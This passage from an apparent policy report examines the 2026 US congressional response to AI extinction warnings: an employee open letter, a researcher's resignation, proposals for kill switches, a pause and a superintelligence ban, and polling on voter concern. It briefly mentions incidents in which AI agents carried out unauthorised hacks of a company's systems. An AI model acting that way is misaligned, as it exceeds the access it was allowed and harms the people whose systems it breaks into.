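The following week, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that once AI automates AI research, its abilities could grow faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that growth, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. An early count found 1,171 signatories, and by September there were more than 1,300.

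The letter's signatories wanted governments to be ready to slow AI progress, but the letter did not call for a slowdown yet. Shivam, in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, explained that it was neither a call for a pause nor a proposal to slow current models. Other coverage missed this distinction. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI down. Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, wrote that more than 1,300 computer scientists had called for the industry to slow down. Some signatories did want a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". But a member of Congress who knew the letter only from this coverage would have thought that all the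 signatories had asked for one.

The companies' leaders were broadly in favour. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters at the Capitol that his company had helped shape the letter's wording. He had also discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model acquires its basic abilities. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, which translated the posts into Croatian, includes his explanation of why those people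 continue. He thought many at OpenAI had not fully taken in the stakes, while people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to get there first because they expected nobody else to act responsibly. He also said that executives who sounded measured in public expressed fear in private.

Two Anthropic researchers quickly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" According to Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026), Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could come in the next few years. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reported that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 percent if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

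Hubinger's figure was close to the median in AI Impacts' latest survey, though the survey question had no ten-year limit. It was new for people inside the companies to say this publicly, under their own names, in the same week.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown. Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said within hours that they agreed. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The two still disagreed about what to do, since Amodei planned to keep building.

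The day after Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, invited his colleagues to a private briefing. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, reported that he cited Coxon's post in his letter. The announced speakers for the briefing, held on 16 September, were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, noted that nobody from an AI company was due to speak.

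Sanders invited both parties, but almost everyone who came was a Democrat. According to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), a Korean report based on NBC's, John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican. Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to create safeguards, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren thought only the last few minutes remained to get meaningful control of AI agents. HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) notes that this was a briefing, not a hearing, so there was no transcript or sworn testimony. Public accounts of it come from people who chose to talk to reporters, and they may well have been the most alarmed people in the room.

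### What members of Congress proposed

Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, described federal lawmakers as still at the "concepts of a plan" stage on 11 September. They had many proposals, and the dates below show when each became public.

| Proposal | Main supporters | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory kill switches for advanced AI | Reps. Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | Late July |
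| Pause on advanced AI | Sanders (I) | August |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar (D) | 3 September |
| Special session of Congress on AI | Rep. Anna Paulina Luna (R) | 9 September |
| New federal regulator for AI | Rep. Ro Khanna (D) | 9 September |
| Urgent talks with China on safeguards and testing | Sen. Chris Van Hollen (D) | 9 September |
| Testing for catastrophic risks | Sens. Amy Klobuchar (D), Ted Cruz (R) and John Thune (R) | 10 September |

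The kill switch bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down, suspend or slow their most powerful systems, and would let the government order them to use it. It is broader than the British amendment, which covered only AI systems in data centres. Kennedy had a separate kill switch bill and asked the Senate to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected, and a single objection blocks passage under that procedure.

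Lieu and another House Democrat, Bill Foster, also wanted a select committee on AI if their party won the House in November. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed one with members from both parties. AI affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, which different committees oversee, and a single committee could study them together. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the House version could compel witnesses to appear. Some Democrats on existing committees disliked the idea because they would lose some of their jurisdiction.

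Sanders went furthest, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, and direct the government to seek international agreements to stop others from building superintelligence. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that he and Casar presented the bill on 23 September and that it would create a new federal agency to oversee advanced AI.

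A week earlier, Sanders had spoken at a Future of Life Institute assembly in Washington, just before Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Both distrusted the companies and wanted curbs on AI. The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment* called this a rare convergence, but their remedies were incompatible. Sanders wanted a treaty with China. According to KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), Bannon wanted to expel Chinese nationals from American AI laboratories and stop any exchange of chips or knowledge.

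The Klobuchar bill had the best chance of passing, because Cruz chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and Thune led the Republican majority. It would have required developers to test their models with government experts, mainly for nuclear and biological dangers. Cruz told a television audience that "this is scary stuff". But company leaders' agreement did not extend to this bill. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Commerce Committee talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the result would let the industry police itself.

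### Members who were not persuaded

One senior Democrat, the ranking member of a committee, told Solender of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." People who came to this lawmaker with extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility, which fits García Martínez's advice not to open a briefing with extinction. The lawmaker still supported a select committee because it could "do that work for me" and spare their staff from learning the subject. Counting the committee's supporters would therefore overstate how many people Coxon had convinced, since people can support it while rejecting his argument.

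Trump rejected the warnings. Asked on 10 September whether he was concerned about extinction, he said he was not and that his worry was falling behind in AI. Four days later, according to Gulf News' *Sanders says AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons*, he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax and compared it to warnings about climate change. Michael Garcia, who left the government's cybersecurity agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that officials were afraid of "getting ahead of the president". He said technology executives had phoned Trump to complain about possible new policies, some of which were then changed or dropped.

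House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that if Congress rushed into emergency regulation, "we will lose the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. His argument is strongest against a pause that binds only American companies. The employees who signed the letter accept much of it, which is why they asked for international tools, and Sanders responded to it by proposing a treaty. The dispute depends mainly on whether China would agree to a treaty and whether anyone could check that it was complying. Johnson's argument is much weaker against a kill switch, since a company that can shut down its own systems doesn't have to build them any more slowly.

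Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI and give money to liberal causes, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Some of these groups have ties to Anthropic staff. Sacks told Fox News that the warnings were a coordinated media operation "designed to scare the public". Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

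There was an organised movement. The Future of Life Institute held its assembly a week after Coxon resigned, and the organisers must have begun planning it earlier. But this doesn't show that Coxon acted for them, and neither Cruz nor Sacks appears to have produced evidence that he did. If he had planned his posts with campaigners, that would be a reason to treat him and them as one source instead of several, but it would not show whether Hubinger's 10 percent figure was too high. The openly acknowledged coordination that summer was between the letter's organisers and OpenAI, which was also lobbying Congress over what the rules should say.

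### What set off the reaction

Some possible causes had been in place for a long time. The Future of Life Institute had organised a call to ban superintelligence in October 2025, with Bannon and Prince Harry among the signatories (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*). The 2023 extinction statement was more than three years old. The approaching election gave Democrats a reason to attack Republican leaders for doing nothing. These factors help explain what lawmakers said and which party said it, but not why so many spoke on 9 September when few had done so on the 7th, because neither the campaigns nor the election date had changed.

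The Hugging Face incident is a better candidate for what prompted Congress to act. Rep. Ted Lieu introduced the kill switch bill with Moran within about two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), which his office published on 6 August, Lieu cited unauthorised hacks as the reason for urgency. Even after Coxon resigned, two of the firmest steps in the Senate concerned the incident. Republican Josh Hawley opened an investigation into it and sent Altman 16 questions, and Richard Blumenthal sent a letter of his own. Coxon himself said that such incidents had made agreements between American companies more feasible.

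But the incident had been public for about seven weeks by then. Sanger and Volz report that until the week of the resignation, many lawmakers had noticed AI only because voters disliked data centres. Congress was in recess for much of those seven weeks, which may have delayed a response, but the burst of proposals began five days before it returned, which The Straits Times dates to 14 September. Lawmakers seem to have started paying more attention to AI when Coxon resigned.

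According to LaCasse, sources close to the Klobuchar negotiations told the news site Semafor that the resignation was the main motive for the bill. NBC's account, as relayed by SBS, instead credits the Hugging Face incident with reviving talks on older proposals. Both accounts may accurately describe what different participants remembered. People are poor judges of which of two recent shocks influenced them, and a named person's resignation makes a better story than a technical report.

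Amodei's essay came out three days after the first burst of proposals, so company leaders' agreement can't have started the reaction, though it may have kept it going. Altman and Anthropic had already said in July that AI might need pacing, and those statements had some effect of their own. The day before Amodei published his essay, Representative Greg Landsman told Solender, "Everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated."

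Coxon spoke out after 1,300 colleagues had already signed a letter, but he had also made a financial sacrifice, which reporters emphasized. Mills (2026) ran under the headline *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. More precisely, he gave up the chance of equity, because Anthropic employees must stay six months before they own any shares and he left after four. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* adds that he still holds shares in OpenAI. Even so, he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value, whereas Amodei and Hubinger did. His sacrifice therefore answered the suspicion, which García Martínez had also met in Britain, that companies exaggerate the danger to attract investors.

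Coxon did not expose any wrongdoing, though the word "whistleblower" suggests that he did. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals. He feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later. His evidence was about what his colleagues believed, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed part of it.

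But the replies Coxon got don't show what most AI company staff think, because people who disagreed with him had little reason to say so in public. The few industry employees in Field's survey tended to think the risks were overstated, though they may not have worked at frontier companies. Still, opinion among "the people building AI" is more varied than Coxon's posts suggest.

Being an insider is also not enough to get this much attention. The Senate had heard from several researchers before. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the Wall Street Journal that this was the first time most politicians had heard from one, which may be true. *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Hendrix, 2024) gives the transcript of a September 2024 hearing whose witnesses included William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google. Blumenthal, who chaired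 the hearing, warned that companies were already cutting corners on safety, but no comparable rush of proposals followed.

According to paddo, Coxon's thread had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike got when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024 over similar concerns. That would put Leike at about 6 million. These figures may overstate how many people saw the posts, since X may count someone who scrolls past a post several times more than once. The view count also can't serve as a separate explanation for the reaction in Congress, because members drew some of those views by sharing and discussing the posts.

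Like Coxon, Leike was a well-informed insider who left a leading company and criticised it in public, so those features alone don't make a warning spread. By September 2026, readers had seen AI agents break into a real company's systems, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident of its own the week Coxon left. Most likely, the incidents made Coxon's warning believable, his resignation gave reporters and politicians a reason to talk about it that week, and earlier campaigning meant that some members of Congress had bills ready. This explanation can't be tested directly, because nobody can observe how people would have responded without the Hugging Face incident.

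The order of events fits Kingdon's scheme well. The proposals for a kill switch, a pause and a ban all predated the resignation, and Lieu and Foster had met the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, about a select committee the week before. Supporters therefore had proposals ready when the issue drew attention. Companies were ready too. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote on 9 September that "the AI policy window is open, for now" and added, "We intend to use it."

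### Sanders's panel in April

Sanders had tried to start this discussion five months earlier. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a 75-minute panel that he streamed from the Capitol on 29 April. The panel included Tegmark, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and two specialists from Beijing, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, who joined by video.

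Their case was similar to the one senators heard in September. Sanders quoted the 2023 extinction statement and complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. All four panellists thought Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity was not too high, and Tegmark put the risk of civilisational collapse higher. He compared humans to the animals in Washington's zoo, which are in cages because they are not the smartest species. Krueger said that three years of warnings had produced little response from government.

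The panel also produced little response, if Sanger and Volz are right that few lawmakers were thinking about anything but data centres before September. Since the convener, one of the main speakers and much of the argument were the same both times, something else must explain most of the difference in response. This counts against the idea that members of Congress had failed to act only because nobody had explained the danger to them.

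It is a weak comparison, though, because so much changed between April and September:

- OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and Coxon had resigned.
- The April panel was a public event, while the September briefing was private and for members of Congress, who could ask basic questions without embarrassment.
- Two of the four April speakers were Chinese. Xue rejected the idea of an AI race between the two countries, which would have pleased few of the legislators who worry about China.
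- In September the speakers included Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and someone who had investigated an actual incident.
- The election was seven weeks away instead of six months.

Hinton's presence probably wasn't decisive. He had appeared with Sanders at Georgetown University in November 2025 (Combs, 2025, *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*), and Congress did not react then as it did in September 2026. But much of the Georgetown event was about jobs, so the two aren't fully comparable.

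Most of the proposals came before the September briefing, so it also cannot be credited with the surge. The briefing had the usual selection effect too, and because only one Republican attended, it provides almost no evidence about how Republicans respond to such arguments.

### What had followed by early December

In mid-September the House had only four working days left before members went home to campaign, and Johnson used some of them for a bill to protect households from higher electricity costs caused by data centres. Cruz said that week that he still didn't know whether the parties could agree on catastrophic risks. Lieu hoped to pass the kill switch bill in the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

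Sanders's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and had not moved by 2 December, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). That day, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Only the president can formally declare a national emergency, so the speech did not change the law, and no vote followed. *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes his complaint that Congress was still letting companies develop and release AI "without even the most basic safeguards".

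Sanders also still relied on the people who had delivered the September warnings. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* reports that he told senators he was no expert but listened to experts, and then quoted Hinton, Bengio and Hubinger. UA.News' *US Senator Sanders calls AI an emergency* adds that he mentioned two former Google DeepMind researchers who had since left leading laboratories over their concerns.

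The day before, House committee leaders had questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, for nearly 12 hours about AI chips reaching China and an alleged Chinese spy. The private briefing on loss of control lasted an hour. Unlike loss of control, competition with China already had committees and staff working on it and supporters in both parties.

The executive branch had taken a modest step before Coxon resigned. Early in the summer, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system in which companies submit new models for a 30-day safety review. The government introduced the system in August. It exempts open models, which anyone can download and adapt. The White House had shared some details of the system with a few companies but not with the public. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for the details, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for them.

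California did more, with Governor Gavin Newsom signing two laws. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models by 2028, and the other creates a register of AI auditors, but neither provides for a kill switch. The legislature had already passed both, so the events of September probably had little influence on them.

Democrats won both chambers in the November election, so from January 2027 they will decide which bills get a vote and which executives must testify. Sanders is due to chair the Senate's health, education and labour committee and plans to reintroduce his bill. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the newly elected senator from Michigan, has backed similar proposals. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override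 his veto.

Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reported that voters had approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres. Sanders treated the results as a verdict on AI, but the measures were about building sites, and people can vote against a data centre because of noise, water or electricity prices without having heard of superintelligence. The results do show that opposing the industry can win votes, which may matter more to a nervous legislator than voters' reasons.

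Some of the most concrete steps came from the companies. Phillips (2026) reported in *Call Me A Radical* that on 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic would wait at least six weeks before pretraining its next model. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve its successors. Common Dreams overstated this as a halt to the development of Anthropic's most advanced models. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards at each stage. They wanted companies to share these standards so that cautious ones would not fall behind. Amodei asked for a legal limit on how fast AI may build itself, and others in the industry immediately attacked the idea. Until Congress passes such a limit, Anthropic can end its delay at any time, and its competitors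 don't have to delay at all.

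## Public opinion and whether it changes AI policy

In September 2026, members of Congress could consult many polls to see whether voters shared Jacob Coxon's fears about AI. Most Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, and large majorities want rules for the companies that build it. But few consider AI one of their top issues, and it is difficult to show that public opinion has changed any law.

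### Polls on extinction and a pause

The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Politico added these together and reported, as Common Dreams quotes it, that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day". About two-fifths of that 63 percent chose "moderate", which could mean 5 percent to one person and 40 percent to another. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none, and that 26 percent thought AI leaders were issuing their warnings as a marketing stunt.

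In the same poll, 48 percent wanted to pause AI development, 31 percent wanted it to continue and 22 percent didn't know. Support for a pause was 58 percent among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 44 percent among those who voted for Donald Trump. Only 13 percent of Harris voters and 16 percent of Trump voters were undecided, so the share must have been much higher among everyone else.

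A week earlier, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress had found much higher support for a stricter measure, the Sanders and Casar bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that 68 percent of the more than 1,300 likely voters polled supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it, with 63 percent support among Republicans. The results came out the day after Coxon resigned, so most of the interviews probably took place before his posts.

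The gap between 48 and 68 percent probably comes more from the questions than from the dates. The best evidence is AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by a group that favours regulation. It asked the same people to choose between policies in several pairs. 21 percent chose a ban on more powerful systems over mandatory safety standards, while 63 percent chose the ban over no regulation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options in September, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down.

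| Poll | Choice offered | Share who chose to stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Ban on more powerful systems, or mandatory standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Stop until safety can be evaluated, or one of three other options | 30% |
| Politico | Pause, or continue | 48% |
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% |
| Data for Progress | Support or oppose a pause plus a ban on superintelligence | 68% |

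A campaigner for a pause and a company lobbyist could each find accurate figures in this table to support their case. Across the polls, most people want more control over AI than there is now. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in mid-September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.

The wording of the AI Policy Institute's options probably helped the standards win. The poll described the standards in some detail, as measures to keep AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the option of no regulation put all responsibility on users. The institute also found that 82 percent agreed that companies should have to show they can control AI smarter than humans before they build it. That was an agree-or-disagree question, and people tend to agree with reasonable statements a pollster reads to them.

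Respondents may also have pictured something different from what the bill defines. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could disempower humanity. A system that only matches people would qualify, and a company lawyer could argue that some models on sale in 2026 already meet the definition. A voter who pictured a machine far more intelligent than any human might support the ban but object to losing a chatbot.

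People also fear several different dangers from AI. Quinnipiac found that 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but 52 percent worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33 percent more about autonomous AI agents. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

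Polls differ on whether young people worry more about AI. In the Associated Press poll, people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 41 percent of voters under 35 said they were more concerned than excited, compared with 73 percent of those aged 65 and over. Many young people may be excited about AI and also think it is moving too fast.

### How much voters care

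Salience is how prominent an issue is in people's minds compared with other issues. A pollster who describes a bill raises the issue for respondents, who have a few seconds to react and give up nothing by saying they support it. In an election, the same people have only one vote for each office and may base it on food prices instead.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, measured belief and salience in the same people. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, and 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. So of the people who expected extinction, only about 7 percent made AI a top issue, barely more than the 6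 percent among voters as a whole. (Because of rounding, the true figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 11 percent.)

It is odd that voters who said AI was likely to end humanity ranked the issue below healthcare. Some may think that no politician can prevent it, or that the parties would handle it equally badly. Others may have chosen "likely" without firmly believing it. Jain and a colleague argued that the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives.

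Even in October, after the warnings from AI company researchers, AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, just behind gun policy, in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). Among registered voters, 44 percent called AI very important to their vote, against 84 percent for the economy. Voters could call as many issues "very important" as they liked, so the 44 percent doesn't show a rise from the 6 percent in The Argument's poll. The parties also differed more on AI's importance to their vote than on its danger, with 54 percent of Democratic voters and 34 percent of Republican voters calling AI very important.

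A legislator might ignore a 68 percent majority for a pause if opponents are more likely to change their vote over the issue, perhaps because they work in the industry. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 68,000 support a pause and 25,000 oppose it. If 3 percent of supporters and 10 percent of opponents would switch, both invented shares, a legislator who backs the pause gains 2,040 votes and loses 2,500.

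How much voters care about an issue can change quickly. Jain pointed to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. The warnings of September 2026 don't seem to have had a comparable effect. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, although most people would not think of extinction risk when asked about their daily lives.

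### Whether messages and events change minds

Campaigners who want to raise the salience of AI have tested which arguments work best. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), from the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, tried out messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. They suggest that existential risk did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction with their own lives.

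The ranking compares messages with each other, so even the message that came last may have moved some people. It also measures the potential to mobilise rather than belief, and someone may accept that AI could kill everyone but see no point in going to a meeting about it. The test took place before the Hugging Face incident, which gave campaigners a real example to use.

A message about jobs or another everyday concern could mobilise people to demand measures that do nothing about loss of control. A parent who worries about chatbots and children could be satisfied with an age limit, and a truck driver who fears for his job with a ban on driverless trucks. Trippenbach and colleagues think that everyday concerns can create political demand for measures that also reduce larger risks. This seems plausible for a law that makes companies test their models.

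Later focus groups suggest putting catastrophe last instead of leaving it out. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reported that one sequence worked with liberal and conservative men and women. It starts with problems people already notice, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then turns to the Hugging Face incident, and ends with future catastrophe. Focus groups are small and their members aren't chosen to represent the country, so the result is a reasonable guide for speechwriters but a poor estimate of how voters in general would react.

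*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* tested the opposite approach, an hour devoted almost entirely to extinction. In March 2026, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

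About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similar rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them. The median rose from about 50 to about 70 percent, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from ranges and a small shift could move the median into the next one.

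Outside events are a much smaller problem here than in Gates's interviews with machine learning researchers, because only about an hour passed between the two surveys. But the respondents had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Before the event, 93 percent of them already agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Half the audience is also missing from the matched results. If none of the missing people changed their minds, the average rise across the whole audience would be about 3 points instead of 6.

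The respondents had also just heard a speaker argue for high estimates, and some may have felt they ought to give one. Soares and Kestin acknowledge this in their write-up, which evaluates an event they ran themselves. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later or asked whether they had taken any action.

Newcomers seemed to change their estimates most. Of the 15 people who said they had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This would help explain why weeks of debate hardly changed the views of the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercises, who already knew the subject. However, the organisers asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might well have decided that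 they had known less than they thought.

### From opinion to law

How much public opinion affects AI policy depends on how far governments follow it. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published *Testing Theories of American Politics*, which examined 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002. For each one they compared the views of people with middle incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income (their stand-in for economic elites) and powerful interest groups, then checked whether the change happened within four years.

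Gilens and Page found that the government adopted a change about 45 percent of the time when about four-fifths of affluent Americans favoured it, and about 18 percent of the time when only a fifth did. Interest groups also had a clear influence. Once Gilens and Page accounted for both the affluent and interest groups, the views of average citizens made almost no difference.

Critics replied that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. On those, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. Omar Bashir argued that the statistical method would make the middle class look weak even if it had real influence. Gilens and Page answered that people who get what they want only because richer people want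 it too have no power of their own. I think the critics have shown that "dominate" is too strong, but we can't tell who was influencing the government from how often rich and middle-income people agree.

The American system of government makes change difficult. Even proposals with overwhelming support among the affluent failed more often than they passed. Given that record, 68 percent support for the Sanders and Casar bill is weak evidence of whether it will pass.

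The sociologist Paul Burstein was more hopeful in a 2003 review of earlier research. He found that public opinion had affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases in which researchers had measured its effect. The effect was usually stronger on more salient issues, and it remained when studies accounted for the influence of interest groups. But pollsters mostly ask about issues that are already prominent, so the studies he reviewed probably overstate how much opinion matters on obscure ones.

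Few researchers have examined the link between public opinion and policy for AI specifically. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared roughly five million Twitter messages about AI from the public with messages about AI from members of Congress between 2017 and the start of 2021. He sorted the messages by whether they presented AI as an economic, geopolitical or ethical matter, then tested whether the public's posts helped predict what members of Congress would post later.

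Schiff found that the public did lead policymakers' attention to AI in general, but only when people discussed its economic side. Members of Congress did not follow when people discussed its ethics. In his email experiment with Kaylyn Schiff, by contrast, state legislators were as willing to click on ethics as on competition. A legislator may be happy to read an email about ethics without wanting to raise the subject in public.

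The method shows who spoke first, but that doesn't establish who influenced whom. If a newspaper reports that robots are replacing warehouse workers, people may post about it that afternoon and a congressman's office two days later, both in response to the newspaper. Twitter users were also unrepresentative of voters, and a politician's message shows only that the politician was paying attention to the issue. Schiff's data end almost two years before ChatGPT's release, and extinction was not one of his three frames. Still, his finding fits the message tests, in which messages about jobs did well and those about existential risk did badly.

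### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. A later version let states keep regulating if they gave up certain federal money for broadband and AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Most voters opposed the ban, so this looks like a good example of a government following public opinion.

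Polls found that more voters opposed the ban on AI regulation than supported it, in line with the Senate's position. The Institute for Family Studies and YouGov surveyed 763 people who had voted in 2024, and 55 percent opposed the ban while 18 percent supported it, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, reported a survey of 1,022 voters in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*. Among Republicans, 50 percent were opposed and 31 percent in favor. Just over half of all voters surveyed said the ban made them less likely to support the budget bill.

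But according to the Institute for Family Studies, Americans did not know about the provision when the House passed it. More than a quarter of its respondents took neither side, and many of the others were probably forming an opinion as they answered. Common Sense Media's poll also gave respondents a reason to say yes, by asking whether Congress should leave state laws alone because a ban could weaken protections for children. If Burstein is right, public opinion on such an obscure provision should have had little effect.

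Organised opposition is a better explanation. Common Sense Media led 77 organisations in asking congressional leaders to reject the ban. Seventeen Republican governors also objected because the ban would have stopped them from enforcing laws they had signed. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a softer version with Ted Cruz, then abandoned it and proposed removing the ban. Her reversal left the ban's supporters without a clear way to save it.

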